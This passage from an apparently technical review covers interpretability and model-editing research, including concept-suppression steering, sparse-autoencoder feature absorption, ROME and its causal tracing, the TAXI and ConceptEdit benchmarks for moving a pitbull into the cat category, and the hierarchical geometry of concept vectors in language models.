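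The suppression test did not include neighbouring concepts either, and there is some reason to expect that suppression would damage them. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computed difference-of-means directions from AxBench data. Because the concepts in a genre share the same concept-free responses, their directions overlapped heavily, with a median cosine (the dot product of directions scaled to length 1) of 0.73. At that cosine, ablating one direction would leave only 47% of the squared length of another, by the 1 − ρ² rule. RePS compares two responses to the same instruction, which may reduce this overlap, but its vectors could still share a component common to all responses that work in an odd topic.

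### Why instructions work well, and later results

An instruction also works by changing activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured the change by running a model on the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. In a story set in a park, an instruction about dogs might have most of its effect just before the model names an animal, while a fixed vector also disturbs the description of the benches.

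Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors whose strength depends on the activation at each token:

h′ = h + α max(0, h·u + b) z

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and u and b determine how the strength varies from token to token. On AxBench, these vectors compared favourably with instructions. The nulling formula in RePS also adjusts its strength to each activation, which is another reason to wish the researchers had used it in the suppression test.

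Other 2026 results have narrowed the gap between instructions and changes inside the model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.64 in the original benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to find and label autoencoder features in the 9B model. Steering with these features scored close to the original LoRA results but below instructions. Poor labels therefore explain much of the low autoencoder score in the first AxBench results.

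Some of the strongest steering makes the text worse. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* repeated its comparison with a minimum rating for fluency and instruction-following. Once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, scores dropped sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects.

All of these later results concern adding concepts, and success at adding does not guarantee success at suppression.

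### Golden Gate Claude and the difference between adding and suppressing

The best-known change to a single feature amplified a concept. In May 2024 Anthropic put a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours, with the feature for San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In the accompanying research, Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its maximum natural strength, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

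This is good evidence that the feature is sufficient to make the model write about the bridge. Suppression tests whether the feature is necessary, and a model may have several ways of representing the same concept. For example, if one direction represented dogs as pets and another represented dogs as working animals, amplifying either would fill the output with dogs, but removing the pet direction would still let the model write about police dogs and sheepdogs.

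At layer 10 of the 2B model, the RePS vectors scored higher than instructions at adding concepts (0.756 against 0.698) but lower at suppressing them (1.205 against 1.397). *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) gives a similar example, using the AxBench score to test steering towards six levels of a scale of learning tasks. Every method scored below 0.51 on the simplest level, "remember", which required suppressing the model's usual elaboration. The best method reached 0.95 on "understand" and 1.40 on "evaluate".

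Amplification also uses only the top of a feature's range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique, accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge when it is very strongly active, but points out that Anthropic's own ratings judged the median text that activates it irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that weaker activity often came from related landmarks, and they argue that the strongest activations affect the output most. This is a reasonable defence of a demonstration that sets the feature to ten times its maximum. However, clamping a feature to zero removes its weak activity too, so it would also alter texts about other landmarks.

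In the same research, a feature for errors in computer code was active when the model read a short program with a misspelt variable name. When researchers clamped this feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted that the program would run and print 3, as if the mistake were not there. Suppression changed how the model handled a problem, as well as what it mentioned. But the feature's natural minimum is zero, so a large negative value may have pushed the model towards treating the code as correct instead of just removing its ability to notice the error.

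### Members that a general feature misses

Suppressing a category through one feature requires that feature to be active whenever a member of the category appears. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature responded strongly to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. That check covered a single object, whereas the category of dogs includes poodles, beagles and hundreds of other breeds.

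Features for general categories often fail to activate on some members of those categories because of feature absorption, in which one feature takes over part of another's role. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this to the penalty that keeps few features active at once, in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for "dog" and one for "poodle". A beagle is (1, 0), and a poodle is (1, 1) because every poodle is also a dog.

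Ideally, an autoencoder would have a dog feature that writes (1, 0) and a poodle feature that writes (0, 1). Both would be active on a poodle, for a total penalty of 2. But if the poodle feature writes (1, 1) by itself, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is only the length of that vector, √2 or about 1.41. The dog feature must then stay off for poodles, which it can do by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so it effectively becomes a feature for "dogs except poodles".

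| | Beagle | Poodle |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Strength of the "dog" feature | 1 | 0 |
| After clamping the "dog" feature to 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| After ablating the dog direction | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Clamping the dog feature to zero removes the beagle but doesn't affect the poodle, for which the feature was already at zero. Ablating the direction removes the dog part of both. Absorption can therefore make clamping miss whole breeds, even though clamping looked like the cleanest method when the dog feature was ideal. Someone who only amplified the feature would not notice the missing breeds, because plenty of dogs would still appear.

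Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small artificial dataset. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature stopped responding in exactly the cases where both occurred.

They then studied autoencoders for real language models, using the first letters of words because the correct answers are known. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S" but stayed off for the word "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction (a cosine of 0.12), but the feature was about five times as strong as the general one usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off greatly weakened the model's ability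 to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the "starts with S" direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, which shows that this part was responsible for the earlier drop.

Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once, so training a larger autoencoder is unlikely to solve the problem. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counted only cases where the main feature was completely off and a single other feature dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, later added a measure that includes partial absorption.

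This evidence comes from spelling, so extending it to dogs is an inference. But the same problem can arise wherever one concept always implies another, as poodle implies dog. The breeds most likely to escape suppression are those common enough in the training text to have their own features. A researcher could look for them by training a simple classifier to recognise dogs and checking where it detects a dog but the dog feature is off. In the spelling tests, such classifiers outperformed the matching feature in every autoencoder. The researcher could then clamp the breed features as well, or ablate the classifier's direction. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead proposes training the autoencoder to represent the hierarchy itself.

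The opposite fault is also possible, and *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for it. In this case, one feature for a whole family replaces the separate features for its members. The change occurs when the weight λ on the sparsity penalty passes a threshold:

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of members active at once, and α is the size of the part that distinguishes each member from the family. The threshold is the value of λ at which a shared feature and separate features give the same loss. A shared feature incurs the penalty λ once but omits all k distinguishing parts, for a loss of λ + kα². Separate features incur the penalty k times, for a loss of kλ. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five, so members that often appear together are easier to merge.

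If the merged family is "dog", clamping its feature would suppress every dog breed. If it is "pet", clamping its feature would also suppress cats, and the autoencoder would have no separate dog feature to clamp instead.

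## Editing facts about dogs and editing what counts as a dog

An edit that changes a model's answer should also change whatever follows from that answer. A model edited to classify the pitbull as a cat, for example, should also stop answering that it barks. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested how far edits changed such related answers. Most used ROME, a 2022 method that rewrites a single fact in a model's weights. This change lasts, unlike the Eiffel Tower edit, which used an added vector.

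### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which hides from the model which landmark the prompt concerns.
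3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token.

If a single restored activation brings back the answer "Seattle", it must carry much of the information needed. The researchers call the size of this recovery the indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks' contribution peaked at 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its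 name.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. The block computes a key k from the subject's name, and the matrix turns it into a value Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To edit a fact, the researchers average the subject's key over a set of short random lead-ins, giving k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, and change the matrix so that k\* leads to v\*:

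W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (u·k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. It makes the edit rely less on directions that many keys share.

The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. For a key k, the output shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (u·k) / (u·k\*)

The fraction at the end is 1 for the edited subject, so that subject gets the whole change. If the fraction for "Labrador" were 0.3 after an edit to "pitbull", "Labrador" would get 30% of the same push towards cats. A subject whose key is perpendicular to u would get none. Whether an edit spreads through a category therefore depends on how much its members' keys overlap, and the method does not ensure that this overlap matches the category's boundary.

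The method works well for single facts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, and tested 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new facts, but the score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

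A ROME edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The search for v\* also penalises changes in how the model continues the phrase "[subject] is a", to preserve what they call the subject's essence. This is sensible for moving a landmark to another city, but it works against an edit that turns a dog into a cat, because the continuation of "A pitbull is a" has to change.

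### Looking for a region that holds dogs

If a model kept its facts about dogs together in a few layers, a researcher could edit those layers to change the whole category. In *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) used causal tracing to look for such layers. They generated their dataset, DARC, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It has about 122,000 facts in 34 groups. They checked 850 of the facts by hand and corrected three.

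The dog set has 25,274 facts, most of which are not about dogs. It starts with the domestic dog and widens through the levels of biological classification to all eukaryotes, including plants and fungi. Each level leaves out the ones before it, so the mammal facts cover only mammals other than carnivores. Causal tracing requires facts that the model gets right, and GPT-2-XL correctly completed only about 20% of the set. For domestic dogs, it correctly completed 362 of 3,301, or 11%.

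| Level | Facts traced | Feed-forward layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic dog | 362 | 16 |
| *Canis* (wolves, jackals) | 836 | 5 |
| Dog-like carnivores | 393 | 15 |
| Carnivores | 549 | 15 |
| Mammals | 849 | 15 |
| Vertebrates and close relatives | 474 | 5 |
| Animals | 903 | 5 |
| Eukaryotes | 648 | 11 |

The layers where facts peaked do not follow the hierarchy. Wolves are the dog's closest relatives in the table, but facts about wolves peaked 11 layers earlier than facts about dogs, at the same layer as facts about animals in general.

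Burger and colleagues also ranked all the layers by their effect and compared the rankings. The average correlation between levels of the dog set was 0.76. The dog set's correlation with a mixed collection of facts from the ROME research was only 0.11, which is the main evidence that related facts use similar layers. Its correlation was 0.62 with the systems of a car and 0.58 with human organ systems.

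However, dogs correlated with birds at 0.79, slightly more than the dog levels did with one another. In the smaller GPT-2-Large, the dog levels correlated with one another at only 0.34, while dogs and car systems correlated at 0.69. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the dataset, because the same two models wrote all the DARC facts from similar prompts, whereas the mixed collection came from elsewhere. Burger and colleagues conclude that the similarity is spread broadly over the whole model and cannot be used to target a specific cluster of information.

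Locating the facts more precisely might not have helped. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each one at several layers. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME uses by default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

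They repeated the test with other goals, including one closer to suppression, in which the edit only had to make the true answer less likely. Across all the goals and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model adds at other layers. This is plausible because all the blocks add to the same running vector. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, including layers far from where tracing placed the fact. So a successful edit to "dog" at layer 6 would not show that the model stores its knowledge of dogs there. These experiments used short English statements about single facts, and categories may behave differently.

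### Turning a pitbull into a cat

Changing "a pitbull is a dog" to "a pitbull is a cat" replaces one object in one statement, so it has the form of a fact target. But it has the consequences of a category target, because the pitbull should take on whatever the model associates with cats. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) introduced a benchmark built on edits of this kind.

A complete edit has to change some answers and leave others alone:

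| Question | Answer after the edit | TAXI measure |
|---|---|---|
| What type of animal is a pitbull? | A cat | Edit success |
| What sound does it make? | It meows and no longer barks | Consistency |
| Is it a mammal? Does it have four legs? | Yes, as before | Invariance |
| Is a Labrador a dog? Does it bark? | Yes, as before | None |
| Is a Siamese a cat? | Yes, as before | None |
| Does a pitbull have a short coat? | Unclear | None |

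Consistency is the share of correct answers about properties that the old and new categories do not have in common, and invariance is the share for properties they have in common. The editor receives only the new category, so the model has to supply every property.

The last row of the table has no obvious answer, because a short coat belongs to the breed and not to dogs in general. TAXI avoids such cases by testing only properties that belong to a whole category. It also has no questions about Labradors or Siamese cats, although ROME's formula predicts that an edit to pitbulls will also affect Labradors if their keys overlap. TAXI therefore measures whether an edit changes the related facts it should, but not whether it also changes facts that should stay the same.

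The benchmark's 976 edits cover animals, plants, foods, drinks, musical instruments and vehicles. Powell and colleagues took 32 animals from eight categories and moved each one into each of the other seven, which makes 224 edits. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the wrong options include the old answer. The researchers tested three ways of editing Llama-2 7B and gave the same task to 19 people, who had to imagine that the change was true.

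| | Edit success | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| People | not tested | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25. The unedited model scores below this on consistency because it correctly picks the old property. After fine-tuning, the model almost always called a pitbull a cat, which would look like success to a researcher who checked only the category name, but its consistency was no better than chance.

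ROME did better without being given the properties, so some of what the model associates with cats did follow the new label. But it failed to change the category in 22% of cases. Even if every correct answer about properties came from the successful edits, consistency among those edits would be only about 0.55. The researchers ran ROME mostly with its default settings, so the penalty that protects the subject's essence may have limited its performance.

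The instruction asked the model to imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat. It scored highest of the three methods, much as instructions did best at suppressing concepts in the comparison with steering vectors. Its invariance score was higher than the unedited model's, perhaps because naming the category in the prompt also hints at the shared properties. Llama-2 7B dates from 2023, and a current model would probably follow such an instruction far better. The scores for fine-tuning and ROME instead measure whether a change in the weights also changes the facts that follow from it.

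The benchmark includes well-known and rarer members of each category, such as the Labrador and the Pekingese for dogs. ROME's consistency was 0.45 for the rarer members and 0.40 for the well-known ones. The gap is small, but it fits the suggestion from work on feature absorption that common breeds are the hardest to affect with a general change to dogs.

### Changing the definition of a category

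Moving the pitbull removes one member from the category of dogs and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried to change categories themselves by giving one concept the definition of another. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from DBpedia, a public database derived from Wikipedia. For dogs, such an edit would make the model complete "The definition of dog is" with a description of a cat or, in a harder version, of a suspension bridge.

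If the model used the new definition, a poodle would no longer count as a dog. To test this, the researchers ask the model whether an instance belongs to the concept, once before the edit and once after it. They score a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and subtract:

Instance Change = (answer before) − (answer after)

An instance that leaves the category scores 1, and one that stays scores 0. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, as percentages, were:

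| Method | New definition reproduced | Instance Change, related concept | Instance Change, unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits several layers | 91.2 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The first column shows results for related concepts; results for unrelated concepts are almost the same. The measure in that column checks one token at a time, so the researchers also had GPT-4 compare the full definitions that the edited models wrote. After fine-tuning, 366 were closer to the new definition and 71 to the old one. Fine-tuning had again taught the model to write the new definition but changed almost nothing else, and the model still placed nearly every instance in the old category.

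ROME and MEMIT moved about a third of the instances. A perfect score might be below 100% for related concepts, since some instances could fit both definitions. Hardly any should fit an unrelated concept's definition, so a model that applied the new definition should score much higher in the last column. The scores there are only slightly higher, which suggests that these edits disrupt the link between instance and category more than they redirect it.

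Results varied a good deal by model. ROME's score for related concepts was 10.6 on Mistral-7B and 14.2 on GPT-J. When the researchers put the new definition in GPT-J's prompt, the score was −18.1, meaning more instances counted as members after the edit than before.

The way ROME edits a model may explain the low scores. An edit to "dog" changes the value the model looks up for that word's key. But a question about whether a poodle is a dog also produces a key for "poodle", which may still lead to "dog" through a separate association. Wang and colleagues traced the concept "publisher" and its instances in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that attention in the early layers played a larger part when the prompt contained both an instance and the concept than when it contained an instance alone. ROME does not edit attention. This explanation is tentative because tracing is a poor predictor of where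 edits work.

In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared making many concept edits in a row with making many fact edits in a row. They used ROME to edit Llama-2 7B and tested the model only after the last edit. For the same number of edits, concept edits scored lower than fact edits and degraded the model's general abilities faster. After 100 concept edits, the model gave 28% of the new definitions, and Instance Change was 10%, meaning that most instances had stayed in their old category.

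The comparison is not quite even, because a definition takes several words while a fact edit often needs only one, and small errors accumulate as a model writes a longer answer. Length cannot explain the low Instance Change, though, because that is measured with a yes-or-no question.

These results also count against trying to suppress a category through hundreds of fact edits, one for each breed and property. After 200 concept edits, the model scored 0 on three of four tests of general ability and under 5% on the fourth. Ma and colleagues trace the damage to the condition number of the edited matrix, which is the most that the matrix stretches any vector divided by the least. Each edit increases the greatest stretch but barely changes the least, so the ratio grows. As it does, a further edit of the same size can disturb existing associations more.

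The remedy, PRUNE, adds up all the edits and compresses any part of the total that stretches vectors more than the original matrix did. After 200 edits, the model gave 36% of the new definitions with PRUNE, compared with 10% without it, and Instance Change was 32% rather than −9%. PRUNE therefore prevented much of the damage, but about two thirds of the instances still did not change.

A category's place in the hierarchy may also matter. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) made edits at the top, middle and bottom of several knowledge hierarchies with MEND, an editor that uses a second network to compute the weight changes. At the largest training size in biology, accuracy was 20.3% at the top, 18.7% in the middle and 40.5% at the bottom. "Dog" would belong to the middle group, since it has animals above it and breeds below it. However, Wang and colleagues found only a minor difference between middle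 and bottom concepts in ConceptEdit, and saw no need to treat them differently.

### Adding a property and checking what comes with it

A smaller change to a category gives it one new property. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, did this with a method called REMEDI, which changes the activation at a single word:

z = h + Wa + b

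Here h is the model's activation for the word, such as "olive", and a is its average activation for a description of the property, such as "is made of metal". The matrix W and the vector b come from training, and z replaces h at one layer. Like a steering vector, this edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it affects only the chosen word.

The properties came from a psychological study in which people listed what they associate with 541 everyday nouns. From these lists the researchers could estimate which properties tend to occur together. Something made of metal is often shiny, for example. They then added a property to a noun in GPT-J and measured the change in probability, in percentage points, of three groups of descriptions:

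| Descriptions | Property stated in the prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the new property (an olive is shiny) | +0.4 | +7.1 |
| Original to the noun (an olive is green) | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Random | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The average change in probability for original properties was near zero because large increases and decreases cancelled out. The properties that became less likely were probably those that conflict with the new one. For example, an olive made of metal is not edible. The model's probabilities for related properties also came closer to human judgements, with the correlation rising from 0.11 to 0.29.

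This looks much better than the results for changes of category, but REMEDI had help that ROME did not. Hernandez and colleagues trained it on pairs of related properties, adjusting W and b so that adding the first property made the second more likely. The test used new pairs, so REMEDI had learned something general. Still, the result does not show that a model infers the consequences of an edit without such help.

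Two properties can often occur together without one implying the other. When the researchers used REMEDI to make GPT-J treat the mathematician Leonhard Euler as someone who worked in opera, the model also wrote that he was born in Venice. Making dogs aquatic in this way might also give them fins. TAXI would count the fins as an error only if one of its questions covered them, and REMEDI's own test would count them in the edit's favor if people often associate fins with being aquatic.

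The researchers trained REMEDI to make the old answer less likely when it replaced facts about well-known people and places, but in the experiments with nouns they trained it only to add properties. Taking "dog" away from a poodle would mean removing many properties at once. Adding a new property had mixed effects on the nouns' original ones, which suggests that it gives little control over what disappears.

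### Newer editors

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on the consequences of an edit, mostly for facts about people and places. *SAKE* (2025) changes activations instead of weights, and treats different ways of asking about a fact as a single edit. On a test of logical implications, it did better than ROME and other weight editors on every measure, including questions that need two steps of reasoning. A version of MEMIT trained on several implications at once did worse than plain ROME, so training on more implications does not always help.

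*ChainEdit* (2025) works out an edit's consequences before changing the model. If an edit gives Alice a new father, the system applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, looks up that spouse, and edits both parents together. If an edit reclassified pitbulls as cats, a similar rule could add "meows" and "has retractable claws" to the edit. The model would then have the right properties because someone had supplied them, which is useful in practice but would be little evidence of whether the model derives properties from categories.

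A model could get some answers on such tests right by copying. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains an editor to spread changes to related facts, found that 31.9% of the answers in a popular test set appeared word for word in the edit itself. Copying is less of a problem in TAXI, because the statement that a pitbull is a cat does not contain the answer "meows".

The opposite risk, changing too much, has also received more attention. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) builds two lists for each edit, one of facts that should change and one of facts that should not. For example, if the United States gets a new president, the first lady should change, but the capital and the currency should not. The lists resemble TAXI's division between consistency and invariance, but they guide the edit as well as the test.

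Category edits have become part of the standard tests for editors that make many changes in a row. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses ConceptEdit alongside two sets of facts. But SAKE's reported gains are for facts, so they do not show that a newer editor could make a model consistently treat a pitbull as a cat.

Even training a model further on new categories may not fully replace the old ones. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) trained language models on one classification, then on a second that grouped the same names differently. The models gradually lost the ability to extend properties correctly within the old groups, but they also ended up worse at this within the new groups than models trained only on the second classification. Traces of the old grouping interfered with the new one. A model retrained to treat pitbulls as cats might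 likewise stop using the old category in its answers but still be affected by it.

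## How dog, mammal and animal are arranged inside a model

Whether an edit to dogs also affects cats, wolves or poodles depends on how a model's representations of these categories relate to one another. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) describe the vector for "dog" as the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it. If a model works this way, a researcher could remove what is specific to dogs without affecting cats.

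### Categories as vectors

The account concerns the last stage of a language model. By then the model has turned the text so far into one vector, λ, and each token y has a fixed vector of its own, γ(y). The model computes the probability of the next token from their dot products, known as logits:

P(y | text) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Stretching the token vectors along one direction and shrinking λ to match would change the angles between the token vectors but leave every probability unchanged, so the raw angles mean little. Park and colleagues therefore first "whiten" the token vectors by subtracting their average and rescaling the results so that they vary equally in every direction.

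A category can be defined by its tokens. "Dog" is subordinate to "animal" because every dog token is also an animal token. A direction represents "animal" if adding it to the text vector makes animal tokens more probable without changing either the relative probability of dog and cat tokens or anything independent of animals, such as the language of the text.

To meet this condition, all animal tokens must have the same dot product with the animal direction. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", adding the direction would favour dogs over cats. All non-animal tokens must share a different value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The value for animals gives the direction a length, so researchers can treat "animal" as a vector and add it to others.

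The right angle follows from the same condition. Adding the animal vector must not change the balance between dogs and other animals, and the vector that does change that balance is the difference between dog and animal. Under whitening, having no effect on something means being perpendicular to it:

animal · (dog − animal) = 0

Put differently, the dog vector contains exactly one full copy of the animal vector. The rule also holds across several levels, so the dog vector is a sum of perpendicular parts:

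dog = animal + (mammal − animal) + (dog − mammal)

Sibling categories form the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Mammal, bird and fish would form a triangle. If their three vectors lay on one line, any move along that line that made fish more probable would also change the relative probabilities of mammal and bird.

### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested this account on Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They computed each category's vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for random words, and the averages were close to these values. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the score for held-out members fell to about 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

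They then calculated how adding a vector for one contrast changes the logits, both for that contrast and for a narrower one inside it. The table gives the average change in the logit difference between pairs of words in Gemma 2B, with the standard deviation.

| Vector added | Change for that contrast | Change for a narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
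| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The odds of a mammal word over a reptile word hardly change on average, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds for a single pair of words often change by a factor of about three in either direction. The animal vector is therefore not neutral between every mammal and every reptile.

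The table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a vector v changes the difference between two tokens' logits by the dot product of v with the difference between their token vectors, regardless of the text. The researchers could therefore calculate these numbers without generating any text. They also used the same words to compute the vectors and to test them.

The test for right angles needed a control, because random vectors with 2,048 coordinates are nearly perpendicular anyway. Across the hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step to its child was close to 0. When the researchers replaced the parent with a random category, the cosine was far from 0. This comparison shows that a child's vector contains the vector of its own parent specifically.

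Surprisingly, shuffling the token vectors also gave right angles, because a parent's words include all of its child's words. For example, if the parent is the average of six perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the child is the average of three of them, the parent's dot products with itself and with the child are both 1/6, so the step between them is perpendicular to the parent even if the words have nothing in common. Park and colleagues therefore computed each vector from its own random 70% of the words. With this change, only the unshuffled vectors still gave right angles.

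*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. This is a strong objection to the polytopes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any three vectors form a triangle, and Park and colleagues accept that "dog", "sandwich" and "running" form a polytope under their definition. The right angles have better support, because they still appeared in the test with separately chosen words. However, they disappear without whitening. This form of whitening works only at the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question.

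### How word statistics produce the pattern

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector ought to do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler origin, which is that related words appear near each other in text. They measured how much more often than chance two words occur together, and found that this excess falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between the words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve is

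f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for "bird" and "animal" (one step apart), and 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps).

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives words vectors whose dot products approximate this excess. Nava and Wyart proved that in a symmetrical tree, the main axes of variation among such vectors follow the tree from coarse to fine. The first axis mostly reflects how general a word is, the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. In many small trees sampled from WordNet, the main axes of both word2vec's vectors and Gemma 2B's token vectors matched these predictions far better than those of shuffled vectors did.

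Nava and Wyart also ran the right-angle test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were close to 0 but not exactly 0, even though these vectors contained no noise. A small calculation with averages shows how this can happen. If the animal category is the average of "bird" and "fish", its dot product with itself is 1.07, and so is its dot product with "bird", which makes a perfect right angle. Adding the word "animal" to the average changes the two numbers to 0.95 and 0.90, and the cosine between the category and the step to "bird" becomes −0.04. General words have different neighbours from specific ones, and this upsets the symmetry. (With so few words, the right angle also owes something to "bird" being part of both vectors, as in the shuffled test.)

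Such a small error hardly matters when suppressing a category. By the 1 − ρ² rule, removing a step with a cosine of −0.04 to the animal vector would reduce that vector's squared length by about 0.2%.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometric arrangement of these categories may be useful to the model, but does not arise because it is useful. They have shown that word statistics are enough to create the pattern, although their theory does not cover how a transformer learns. If the arrangement comes from text, categories that appear in similar contexts should be close together. Dogs should then be closer to cats than to wolves, despite being more closely related to wolves, because writing about dogs and cats often mentions the same things, such as vets, gardens and sofas. Nava and Wyart also excluded candidate words with more than one meaning, so their results do not cover a case like "hot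 dog".

### What happens before the final layer

Most interventions change the middle of a model, where the evidence for a tidy hierarchy is more mixed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tested four models there. For each parent category, the researchers computed a direction in the activations of its members. They checked whether these directions identified the right parent, and then subtracted one parent's direction and added another's to see whether the model's answer changed. They included only relations that the models already knew. For organisms, the results were:

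| Model | Parent identified correctly | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The specific directions matter. Random directions of the same size almost never worked, averaging 0.0014 across five subject areas on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.56 for the real ones. But in Qwen3 14B, a researcher could read an organism's parent category from the activations four times out of five and change the model's answer only about one time in eight.

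The directions can also classify an animal correctly at one level of the hierarchy and incorrectly at another. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives) but also placed them among fish instead of mammals.

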